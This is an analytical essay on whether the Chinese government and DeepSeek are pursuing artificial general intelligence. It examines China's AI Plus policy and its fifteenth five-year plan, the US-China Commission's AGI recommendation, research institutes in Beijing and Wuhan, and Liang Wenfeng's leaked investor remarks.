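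The opinions contain no budget. The State Council asks for more financial and fiscal support, long-term and "patient" capital, and government purchasing. It leaves the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning ministry, to coordinate the work.

Chan is right that the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* doesn't appear in the Chinese text. The drafters don't describe human-level AI under another name either. Johnson finds AGI in the document partly through a loose paraphrase. He writes that the State Council urged companies to adopt "operating logics rooted in general intelligence", but the Chinese phrase, *jiyu rengong zhineng* (基于人工智能), means "based on artificial intelligence".

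Johnson makes a similar leap from a meeting that the industry ministry held in June 2025. Officials there called for coordinated planning of "general large models and industry-specific large models", and he concludes that AGI had entered "the operating system of national industrial strategy". A general large model is a system like ChatGPT, while an industry-specific one is built for a field such as steelmaking. The ministry was asking for both, and general models were already on sale.

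Still, a government might want AGI without naming it in a plan about adoption, and some passages in AI Plus would be useful to a laboratory trying to build it. The State Council asks for research on AI's basic theory, exploration of several technical paths, new model architectures and more efficient training. It also wants faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. In the item on talent, it encourages young researchers to explore AI's "no man's land" (*wurenqu*, 无人区), an expression Xi used in 2018. These passages give some basis to the state-backed scientists who, as Qian describes, cite AI Plus to justify AGI research.

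The wording of AI Plus refutes Johnson's claim that it codifies AGI-linked targets, because the State Council set percentages and dates only for adoption. But the State Council did order both frontier research and adoption, which is consistent with his larger claim that Beijing wants the two together.

The numerical targets matter because lower-level officials can copy them. In July 2026 Chongqing's AI plan for 2026–2030 repeated the national target of more than 90% by 2030 and added a local target of a core AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan. A mayor can report progress towards either figure much more easily than progress in unexplored areas of research.

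### General AI enters the five-year plan

China's legislature approved the current five-year plan, the country's fifteenth, in March 2026. The plan runs to 2030 and, unlike AI Plus, uses the term "general artificial intelligence". In the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, the Chinese text encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. The same sentence ends with *tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing* (探索通用人工智能发展路径), "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That clause includes no date, budget or responsible agency.

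Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the phrase in the 2026 plan the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the 2017 plan used the same Chinese term. Trivium's claim could still be right if the term didn't mean AGI in 2017, but then other evidence would be needed to show that it does in 2026.

The next sentence in the plan calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific ones to develop side by side. The drafters treat general-purpose models as existing products to improve and put to use, but they are still looking for a path to general AI. That suggests they meant more by "general AI" than a versatile chatbot, though not necessarily a machine that equals people at everything. Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), translates the term as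 "general-purpose AI" and says it refers to the uses of the tool, not to human-like intelligence. But she also says the word "pathways" implies a longer-term goal, and a goal that is still years off can hardly be the general-purpose chatbots that Chinese companies already sell.

"Explore" is a cautious verb, and the plan uses stronger language for other goals. The same section calls for faster breakthroughs in AI's basic theory and core technologies. Elsewhere the plan orders "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AGI is not on that list, nor is it on the plan's list of future industries that should become new sources of growth, which includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, 6G and embodied intelligence. If China's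 leaders expected AGI by 2030 and thought it would decide the balance of power, they would have had good reason to put it on both lists.

Trivium China suggests that Beijing is cautious because it may doubt that building ever-larger models is the only route to more general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Such doubt would fit the research that Hannas and Chang describe at state-funded institutes. The leadership could have either reason without thinking AGI impossible, but either would make it unlikely to bet heavily on AGI soon.

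Readers of *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a LessWrong discussion, interpreted the phrase differently. One objected that it was old and might only mean general-purpose AI. Another replied that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans matter more because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on carrying them out. A third noted that the 140-page document had less than half a sentence on what might be the most important invention in history, and guessed that the drafters didn't understand what it meant.

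The point about promotion is sound in general, but it applies less to this phrase than to most of the plan, because "explore" sets no target for provincial leaders to meet. Costigan compares the plan with the government work report, which sets the agenda for a single year. The 2026 report did not mention AGI, which she says "isn't pressing enough to be included in the one-year plan".

The phrase is nevertheless new evidence for the believer. The country's main planning document now treats general AI, in some sense stronger than today's products, as worth pursuing. ChinaTalk's Skeptic did not have to account for this in April 2025. The phrase supports the belief that AGI is possible and worth some research, which few skeptics dispute, but does little to support the belief that AGI is near.

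### Where AI stands among Beijing's priorities

Skeptics often say the leadership sees AI as one industrial priority among several. RAND contrasts talk of a "race to AGI" in Washington with a less abstract discussion in Beijing, where officials care about what AI can do for health care, manufacturing, agriculture, robotics and the armed forces. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", and attributes this to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy focus. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds an emphasis on broad deployment in the new five-year plan.

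They are right about what Beijing wants AI for, but "one among several" understates how much Beijing now cares about it. Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, when he says AI was "a sideshow". Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Before the plan came out, Arcesati wrote in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology".

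Counting mentions of AI can also mislead, because many of them are instructions to use AI in schools, clinics, farming or government offices. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had by then made seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models. AI as a whole probably ranks above most other technologies in the leadership's priorities. AGI is one of the research topics within AI, and it ranks well below chips.

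### Ding Xuexiang on competition

ChinaTalk's Skeptic and Believer disagree about Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise to avoid "unrestrained international competition." The Believer suspects it is only diplomacy, which is reasonable, since a government that was racing might promise the same thing to look responsible and encourage its rival to slow down.

The leaders' statements to their own officials are a fairer test of the promise, and in those they sound as if they care about winning. Xi wanted "superiority" in AI, and the five-year plan calls for gaining the strategic initiative amid "fierce international competition" (激烈国际竞争). The Believer is right that Ding's words don't show that China has opted out of competing.

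But Ding ruled out only unrestrained competition, and the domestic texts also call for restraint. The five-year plan says that infrastructure should run moderately ahead of demand but "not excessively" so, and that government investment should avoid premature and wasteful building. Its call to seize the commanding heights in AI refers to "AI industrial applications" (人工智能产业应用制高点). Beijing intends to compete hard, and the contest it describes to its own officials is mainly over who makes the best use of AI. Ding's statement adds little evidence for either position, because the Believer can dismiss any reassurance as diplomacy and the Skeptic can't prove that it was sincere.

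### Does spreading AI help to build AGI?

Johnson's best argument is that adoption and frontier research are "mutually reinforcing." He says adoption brings in money and political support, while frontier research gives China control over the technology and opens a path to AGI. If he's right, skeptics can't infer from an application-first plan that the leadership is indifferent to AGI, even if the plan never mentions it.

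Chinese planners do expect deployment to advance AI research. In AI Plus, the State Council wants demand from new applications to drive research, and the five-year plan tells developers to use "high-value scenarios" both to deploy their models and to upgrade them. This is plausible, because paying customers finance the next model and their use of the current one shows engineers where it fails. Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and the US AI Action Plan, including the wish to speed up both development and diffusion, and people don't take the American plan as evidence that OpenAI has lost interest in AGI.

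Johnson has therefore rebutted one argument that China is indifferent to AGI, without giving evidence that it is committed to building it. A government that cared only about productivity would also subsidise computing, fund basic research and push companies to adopt AI. An observer can't infer China's goal from the plan if a government committed to AGI would adopt the same one.

The two aims also stop reinforcing each other when both need the same chips, because a chip being used to answer customers' questions can't train the next model at the same time. RAND reports that American export controls force Chinese companies to ration their computing power and to choose between near-term progress on models and longer-term resilience to sanctions. A state that put AGI first would at some point have to favour large training runs over ordinary users.

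The planners have not clearly made that choice, but the wording of their plans has shifted slightly towards users. In August 2025, the State Council called for faster engineering work on ultra-large computing clusters, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably need. Under the five-year plan of March 2026, officials are to *lunzheng* (论证) building such clusters, meaning to examine whether it is justified. Under the same paragraph, they are to lower the cost of computing for small and medium-sized businesses, with no such preliminary step.

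## Whether there is a state AGI project

China's published plans contain no crash programme for AGI, but a state could run one without announcing it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China, published an annual report whose top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

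### The Commission's evidence

The recommendation appears in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The Commission wanted Congress to provide multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which would put them ahead of other orders.

The Commission's evidence about China concerns AI in general. It cites the 2017 plan, the first announcement of AI Plus, and state-led investment in semiconductors of more than $150 billion since 2014. A chip fund announced in May 2024 might bring the total close to $200 billion. This is a serious commitment, and an AGI project would need the chips, but so would makers of phones, cars and missiles. The Commission also cites Project 596, the national programme that produced China's atomic bomb in 1964. Project 596 shows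 that the Chinese state can run a programme like the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't show that one exists for AGI.

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete on the same day as the Commission's report, Garrison Lovely writes that the report's 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asks why, if Helberg had solid evidence that China is rushing towards AGI, the Commission left it out, though he doesn't claim that China isn't doing so.

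The Commission had good reason to include evidence of a state AGI project. It had held a hearing on emerging technologies, which Helberg co-chaired. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, the testimony of a CSET witness, covers investment trends and the institutions behind China's commercial AI.

Lovely also finds technical mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". These are embarrassing but have no bearing on what China is doing. His complaint about the definition of AGI matters more. The Commission defines AGI both as matching or exceeding humans and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different goals, so it's unclear which one the Commission thought China was racing toward.

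Lovely's article quotes a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who relays what the physicist Steve Hsu heard from investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, yet he found no Chinese Manhattan Project. People there were confident they could catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit backing from the top. This account is second-hand and predates DeepSeek's success. Hsu also thought Chinese science was very good at large projects once the government had set a clear target, so the absence of a programme in 2024 doesn't mean China would be slow to start one.

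The Commission may have evidence it can't publish. In 2025 it put a recommendation about the race in advanced technologies in a classified annexe, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The public recommendations the newspaper describes include a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030 but no AGI programme.

By March 2026 the Commission was describing China's strategy rather differently. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but attributes China's advantage to the data its factories generate as they adopt AI. It warns that China could build this advantage even if American controls on training chips succeed. That would be a competitive problem for the United States whether or not China is racing to AGI.

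### Beijing and Wuhan

The better evidence for a state project comes from research institutes that openly name AGI as their aim. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in September 2020 and became its first director. He had returned to China that year from the University of California, Los Angeles, where American defence agencies had funded some of his work. He started the institute on the premise that language models trained on ever more data are a dead end.

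Zhu is also chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan, a city of heavy industry and universities about 700 miles from Beijing. In their study of the city, Hannas and colleagues describe two projects that they pieced together from government notices, institute websites and Chinese newspapers.

The first project began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform". Its immediate purpose was to get AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. The Institute of Automation also leads Wuhan AI Research, which opened that December with a planned staff of 200. The two institutes and Huawei developed Zidong Taichu, a model that handles several kinds of data and, according to its developers, has 100 billion parameters.

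The second project is a "large-scale social simulator". In November 2022 Peking University set up an institute to build it, with Zhu as chief scientist. The simulator is a virtual society of software agents that have values and needs. Its developers say it can include millions of agents, and they feed it data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to try out a policy before adopting it, or to get early warning of trouble. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and listed monitoring the movement of people among its uses. The developers expect the AI to become more intelligent by interacting with the society it helps to manage, and eventually to develop into AGI.

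Hannas and colleagues conclude that Wuhan is a test bed for a nationwide rollout, and they call AGI a national goal. The institutes describe their ambitions in those terms, and Wuhan AI Research's slogan is about "serving the whole country". The central government also funds AGI research by name. The National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main funder of basic science, issued a guide to AGI projects for 2025. Hannas and colleagues cite one of its topics, on simulating many agents at once, as confirmation that the state backs the Wuhan simulator. But the passage they quote describes that kind of research without mentioning Wuhan.

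The computing power is modest for a national AGI effort. The Wuhan AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, up from 100 when it opened, and was serving 300 companies. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly one petaflop at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the centre was equivalent to about 400 H100s, if it measures capacity in the same way. All of Wuhan's computing centres, which belong to a national network, were due to reach a total of 30,000 petaflops in 2025. On the same assumption, that is equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, less than a third of one of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building, and it is divided among many sites and users.

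### Why some Chinese scientists doubt language models

If AGI doesn't require enormous clusters, though, a small amount of computing power is weak evidence of low ambition. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that influential Chinese scientists are pursuing AGI through approaches other than large language models. The team collected public statements by leading researchers, then searched for papers since 2021 with mainly Chinese authorship that discussed both AGI and language models. Of the 78 papers found, the lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. A neuroscientist on the team read the other 63 and picked out 24 that addressed obstacles to getting from language models to AGI.

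The scientists' main objection concerns how a language model learns. It trains on an enormous amount of text with one narrow task, predicting the next word or piece of a word, and so learns which words tend to occur together. It doesn't learn by pushing a cup off a table and watching it fall, so its information about the physical world comes only from what people have written. Zhu calls this approach "big data, small task" and thinks such a system will always be weak at understanding causes.

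His alternative is "small data, big task". An AI with a real or simulated robot body acts on its surroundings and observes the result. If it predicted that a cup would stay put and the cup falls, it learns something about causes, perhaps from a single example. It can also keep gathering new experience indefinitely, whereas the supply of human writing is limited, and many machines can share what each has learned. CSET researchers, responding to American critics of Silicon Valley's focus on AGI, report that several leading Chinese scientists consider this "embodied" AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

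Zhu holds that a general AI must also handle tasks that nobody defined in advance and set tasks for itself, so it needs values to decide what is worth doing. BIGAI therefore tests a system's values as well as its vision, language and movement. Hannas and colleagues point out that this idea has political appeal. Party officials worry about what a language model might say, and Zhu offers them a machine that would hold the right values from the start, though nobody has shown that he can build one.

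Brain-inspired research is a separate approach that copies how the brain works more than how a child learns. In an ordinary neural network, artificial neurons pass numbers to each other, and during training an algorithm works backwards from each error to adjust all the connections. That takes a lot of computation, and training the network on something new can erase what it learned before. Zeng Yi at the Institute of Automation works with "spiking" networks, in which neurons send brief pulses whose timing carries information. Xu Bo, who directs the institute, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming suggest replacing the usual training algorithm with rules closer to biology, which change a connection according to when the neurons on either side of it fire. If this worked at scale, a machine might keep learning for as long as it is in use and need much less power.

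Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects AGI to combine language models, embodiment and imitation of the brain. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, also wants models to be "embodied in the world", but says making language models larger "still has a long way to go". These scientists think language models are insufficient by themselves, a much milder view than Zhu's.

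The study shows that senior people are taking part in this debate. It can't show how common each view is, because it collected examples of criticism and didn't count the papers that were optimistic about language models. Several of the 24 papers propose ways to improve language models, such as more efficient fine-tuning. The study dates from January 2025, and language models' later progress in mathematics and programming has weakened the objection that they can't reason, while the objection about the physical world has held up better.

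### Research agenda or crash programme?

The Chinese state funds several approaches to AGI while it spreads AI through the economy, as CSET's researchers say. A national science foundation publishes a guide to AGI projects, which is evidence against some skeptics' claim that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

But funding a line of research is different from running a crash programme. The Manhattan Project had a deadline set by fear of a German bomb, one authority in charge, and first claim on scarce materials and people. The Chinese institutes' public records show none of these. Two separate groups, one around the Institute of Automation and the other around Peking University, Tsinghua University and BIGAI, are following different theories, and they also have to satisfy business customers and city managers. The largest research staff Hannas and colleagues give for Wuhan is the planned 200.

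Pursuing several approaches at once doesn't by itself show whether China has a state AGI project. The Manhattan Project did so because its leaders didn't know which would work and could afford to try them all. But a government that thinks AGI is decades away might spread its money in the same way, as ordinary science policy. The two cases differ in scale and urgency, and the known figures for Wuhan are small and suggest little urgency.

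Hannas and colleagues compare China's support for alternative routes to AGI with its investment in solar panels, which gave it at least 75% of world production. But solar panels already worked when China began to subsidise them, and the state could measure success by price and output, whereas nobody knows whether a social simulator or a spiking network will lead to AGI. The comparison fits robots much better. Beijing has made embodied AI a strategic priority sector, according to Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*, and many leading Chinese makers of humanoid robots planned to go public in 2026. A government that wanted a robot industry would support the same research whether or not it believed Zhu's theory of AGI.

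Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". As a description of the leadership's main purpose, this fits the evidence better than Hannas and colleagues' account of a national effort to reach AGI, though it is too absolute if it covers every official who funds science.

### The armed forces

The People's Liberation Army would be an obvious place for a secret Chinese AGI programme. USCC lists the military uses of AI as unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", which means influencing what an enemy thinks. None of these requires a machine that can match people at everything. Two years later, USCC reported that the army was actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. That shows strong demand for computing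 power, but an army could use those chips without building AGI, for example to analyse satellite images or steer drones.

The military's official documents also refer to AI in general. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war that relies heavily on AI. Officers and military academics speculate much more freely in newspapers and journals, and believers may quote them as if they spoke for the high command. An officer's essay on AGI in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, is evidence that the subject is open for discussion, but it would be evidence of doctrine only if the same idea appeared in regulations, training or equipment orders. China keeps most of its operational doctrine secret, so the lack of a public military plan for AGI only weakly supports the skeptics.

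### What a hidden programme would leave behind

A large secret programme would be hard to hide completely because it would take resources that others want, most importantly chips. To compete with the leading American companies, it would need a large share of China's own supply. Chinese companies would then struggle to get chips at home and rent them abroad, which is what they do. The Commission's 2026 report, according to UA.News, still found a significant gap in computing power between the United States and China, and found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. But American export controls explain the same behaviour without a secret programme, so the shortage alone doesn't show whether one exists.

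Requisitioned data centres would be a clearer sign. If the state took over a centre such as Wuhan's, hundreds of businesses would lose a service they relied on, and some would complain or miss deadlines. This would look different from a general chip shortage, which would raise computing prices for everyone rather than suddenly cut off particular customers.

Electricity use is a weaker clue to a state AGI project in China than it would be in most countries. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, and many Chinese factories use that much. Satellite photographs might show the cooling equipment, but not what the computers were doing.

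Researchers are harder to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb, because their leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. A Chinese AGI programme would need many of the few hundred people who know how to train the best models, and their colleagues would notice if they left their companies and stopped writing papers. The public record suggests this has not happened, since Thompson found Chinese researchers publishing more on self-improving AI in 2026.

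All these tests could miss a small programme. A few dozen scientists working on new algorithms with a thousand chips would look like any other laboratory, so outsiders could not rule one out. But a project of that size would not mean that China had staked its resources on AGI, and believers claim that China is racing to build it. The signs of a large programme that should be easiest to see are missing, although this does not prove that no such programme exists.

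### AI 2027's forecast

The most detailed public forecast of a Chinese AGI project is in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 that the country is falling behind and begins to nationalise AI research. The companies start sharing what they know, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company. The state builds a guarded development zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips. The collective soon has nearly half of the country's AI computing power.

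By December 2026 there was no public sign of a merger, a development zone or a diversion of chips on that scale. DeepSeek, the closest real counterpart to DeepCent, was still an independent company, and its founder had explained his plans to investors in May. The merger takes about a year in the scenario, so its absence in December does not clearly contradict the forecast. But the zone and the redirected chips come first in the scenario, and by December both would have been under way for months.

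The co-authors were more accurate about China's circumstances. They expected a shortage of chips to hold Chinese companies back and the leadership to become more worried about advanced AI. China's security minister and *Qiushi* both published warnings about it in the autumn of 2026. In November the government proposed restricting exports of frontier AI models, according to a bulletin listed on the USCC's *Research* page. Such rules would give the state more control over what its companies release, a step towards the China described in the scenario, but they would not pool the companies' researchers or chips.

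## DeepSeek and its founder

The believer's best evidence is Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and still controls it. He has said since the month DeepSeek was named that it exists to build AGI, and he has put about $3 billion of his own money into the company. The Chinese state's aims for DeepSeek are a separate matter and much harder to establish.

### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

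Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. In May 2023 he gave his first public interview after more than a decade in business. "We're going to do AGI," he told 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. Liang thought that human thinking might essentially be a process of putting language together, and that if so, human-like AI could emerge from language models. He wanted to test this, and admitted that he probably couldn't give a commercial reason for trying.

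Liang's chip purchases are stronger evidence of his commitment than his statements. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, High-Flyer invested 1 billion yuan in a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Liang said that a fund needed only a few chips for trading, and that he had bought the rest out of curiosity about the limits of AI. Outsiders can't check how High-Flyer used the chips. When Yu asked how to tell AI believers from speculators, Liang gave criteria that High-Flyer meets. He said that believers are there before the boom and after it, and are more likely to buy chips in bulk than to rent them for short periods.

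Liang said "our destination is AGI" in his second interview, in July 2024, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The interviewer had asked why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's published design. Liang answered that copying made sense for a company that wanted to sell applications, but that a company that wanted AGI had to get more out of limited resources. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because less efficient model designs and training methods doubled the amount they needed and learning less from the same data doubled it again.

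So the AGI goal explained a specific and expensive engineering decision. By then, that decision had led DeepSeek to produce a new version of "attention", the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The new version needed only 5–13% of the memory the common design used.

### The leaked transcript

In May 2026 Liang held a four-hour online meeting with the investors in DeepSeek's first outside financing. In late July a PDF of a purported transcript began to circulate on the Chinese internet. DeepSeek has not authenticated it. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, Fan and Li (2026) wrote that Bloomberg had not verified the posts and that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions. Momentum Works, a firm that follows Asia's digital economy, published an English translation of some of the answers,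 warning that Liang had not confirmed them and that the translation might contain errors.

Reports from before the leak support its gist. On 22 May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors AGI research would come before commercialisation. In June, Liu's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026) described the four-hour meeting and paraphrased several remarks that attendees were passing around, including one that AGI is a big enough matter by itself and "everything else is just a process". South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI.

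His reaction to the leak is some further evidence. DeepSeek suspended its second round of financing days after the posts went viral. People who spoke to Fan and Li said this was partly because online reports of his comments had frustrated him. A complete invention is unlikely to have annoyed him so much, though a distorted account might have.

The themes Liang kept returning to, AGI and restraint, are safer evidence than any one sentence, because versions of his remarks differ. In the Momentum Works translation, he says flatly that the government "won't give me a single cent", but in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he is describing what would happen if the company failed.

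### From chain of thought to robots

According to TechNode's summary of a Chinese report on the transcript, Liang's path to AGI starts with chain-of-thought reasoning, followed by agents, then continual learning, and eventually embodied intelligence. He wants AI to do much of the work of improving itself before the last step.

Models that use chain of thought, such as DeepSeek's R1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Agents apply this kind of reasoning to longer tasks. Liang puts coding agents ahead of agents for finance or medicine because they can do so much, including work for DeepSeek's own researchers.

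Liang wants a model capable of continual learning, which means that it keeps what it learns from experience. An ordinary language model stops learning when its training ends, so users have to supply the relevant background again for each new task. Liang told investors that no one in the world had found a method that really worked, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but no success yet.

DeepSeek spends very little on this problem. Liang said it needed ideas more than chips or full-time staff, and compared the search to a lucky dip, where anyone can reach in and no one knows who will pull out the prize. He considers this step the most important, but it is also one of the cheapest because nobody yet knows what to spend the money on. Spending alone can therefore be a misleading measure of belief in AGI.

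One investor said that continual learning was what people abroad called recursive improvement. The two are different, since a model could remember everything its users taught it and still be unable to design a better model. Liang connects them by arguing that an AI that could learn continually would greatly speed up DeepSeek's research. He wants each new model to be useful to DeepSeek first, so that it helps build the next one sooner, which he called "the fastest route to AGI". At the time of the meeting, AI was doing this work at DeepSeek only together with people, which is an early form of recursive self-improvement.

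Liang puts embodied AI at the end because he thinks most people's needs are physical. He said an ordinary person needs a robot more than a computer for food, clothing, housing and travel. He hopes an AI that can build its own successor will also be able to build the next robot. Song-Chun Zhu, in Beijing, would start with embodied AI instead.

DeepSeek has begun investing in robots before achieving AGI. It bought 2% of the robot maker Unitree and agreed to lead a financing round worth tens of millions of dollars for the robotics start-up Winverse AI, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. Both investments are small compared with what DeepSeek has raised.

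Liang does not expect a "singularity", the moment in many accounts of self-improving AI after which progress runs away from human control. He told investors that the process has "no critical point, but it is non-linear". Each model speeds up research on the next, so progress may accelerate without AGI arriving on any particular day. He also sees no ceiling to what larger language models can do, in China or in America. A skeptic who quotes Liang only as saying that AGI will come gradually would leave out his expectation that progress will speed up.

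### What DeepSeek refuses to build

DeepSeek gives low priority to generating video and 3D objects, and to "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Liang thinks these may be useful products, but calls world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence, according to ChinaTalk. He also has little interest in consumers. In 2025 DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products, and kept them only because users were loyal. He treats hallucination, in which a model makes things up, as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix eventually.

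He reasons that a product built around today's models will soon be out of date, while a company with a much more capable model will find products easy to make. According to Liu, Liang also said that if AGI comes to account for 20% of GDP, companies that want 5% will lose to those that want 1%, and those will lose to companies that want 0.1%. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that technology founders are not known for such restraint.

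DeepSeek's restraint is better evidence than the interviews, because the company gave something up. Its chatbot was one of the best-known consumer products in the world in early 2025, yet DeepSeek considered shutting it down. A company that used AGI as a slogan to sell chatbots would not have considered that.

DeepSeek has become more commercial since then. In 2024 the journalist who interviewed Liang described DeepSeek as the only one of China's seven large-model start-ups to have given up the "want it all" approach of pursuing both research and products. In 2026, when an investor asked how he would balance AGI research against the demands of the stock market, Liang replied, in Momentum Works' translation, that "we want it all". He spoke of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year, and said DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models if technical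 progress stopped. Such a fallback is normal for a company seeking 50 billion yuan, and Liang still described the income as a way to pay for research.

### Chips and labelled data

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. The number of chips it had was already disputed. The company acknowledged having 10,000 Nvidia A100s, while Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis guessed that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips.

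In circulated versions of the 2026 transcript, Liang puts computing power at about one twentieth of the American level and says that DeepSeek would spend 20 billion yuan on chips if it could. That is two-fifths of the sum he was raising at the time. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones that American export rules keep out of China. He said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry.

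These remarks help explain why no one in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, a question that ChinaTalk's debate left open. The Believer blamed export controls, while the Skeptic blamed investors' lack of belief. The Believer's answer fits DeepSeek's case better. By the summer of 2026 the company had a founder who believed in AGI and investors willing to pay for it, but it was still short of chips. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) ("Details of DeepSeek's 100-billion financing revealed") reports that DeepSeek doubled the size of its second financing round partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising.

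DeepSeek was short of labelled data as well as chips. Liang told investors that half of its core researchers were labelling data, which involved preparing and checking by hand the examples that models learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic had started this work earlier, while Chinese companies had done it seriously for only about half a year. Liang expected DeepSeek to need another year to catch up, and thought more money would make little difference.

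### Dates, winning and danger

Liang clearly accepts that AGI is possible and that it deserves resources ahead of other goals, which are two of the four claims that make up "AGI-pilled". His position on the other two is less clear.

He said in 2024 that AGI "could be two, five, or ten years" away and would in any case come within our lifetimes, but that people inside DeepSeek didn't agree on a roadmap. Ten years is about the latest forecast that still fits the phrase "within years rather than decades" in ChinaTalk's definition. In 2026 two investors asked him when continual learning would be solved, and in the answers Momentum Works translated, he gave neither a date.

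Liang doesn't run DeepSeek as if he expected AGI within a year. Researchers rarely work overtime, and assigned tasks are supposed to take up no more than half of their working hours. ChinaTalk concludes that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". But Liang believes that tired people do worse research, so he could run the laboratory this way even if he were in a great hurry.

Liang has given little sign that he thinks the first company to reach AGI will be impossible to catch. In 2023 he told Yu that neither big companies nor start-ups would find it easy to gain a crushing technical lead quickly. In 2026 he predicted that three or four Chinese developers would survive, separated only by time and cost, and that none would make windfall profits. He also promises to keep publishing DeepSeek's strongest models for anyone to use, which would make little sense if he expected a lead to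 decide everything.

Liang has national ambitions. In 2024 he said that Chinese AI "can't be in the position of following forever". But he was complaining that Chinese companies copied other people's inventions, and he wanted them to contribute to the "global innovation wave" instead. Chinese scientists in many fields would say the same.

Liang believes that AI speeds up AI research. Many Americans conclude from the same premise that no one could catch the leader, but Liang doesn't draw that conclusion in the answers that Momentum Works published. He may think that ideas spread too quickly for anyone to stay ahead, since he said in 2024 that there are no secrets in technology and that copying takes only time and money.

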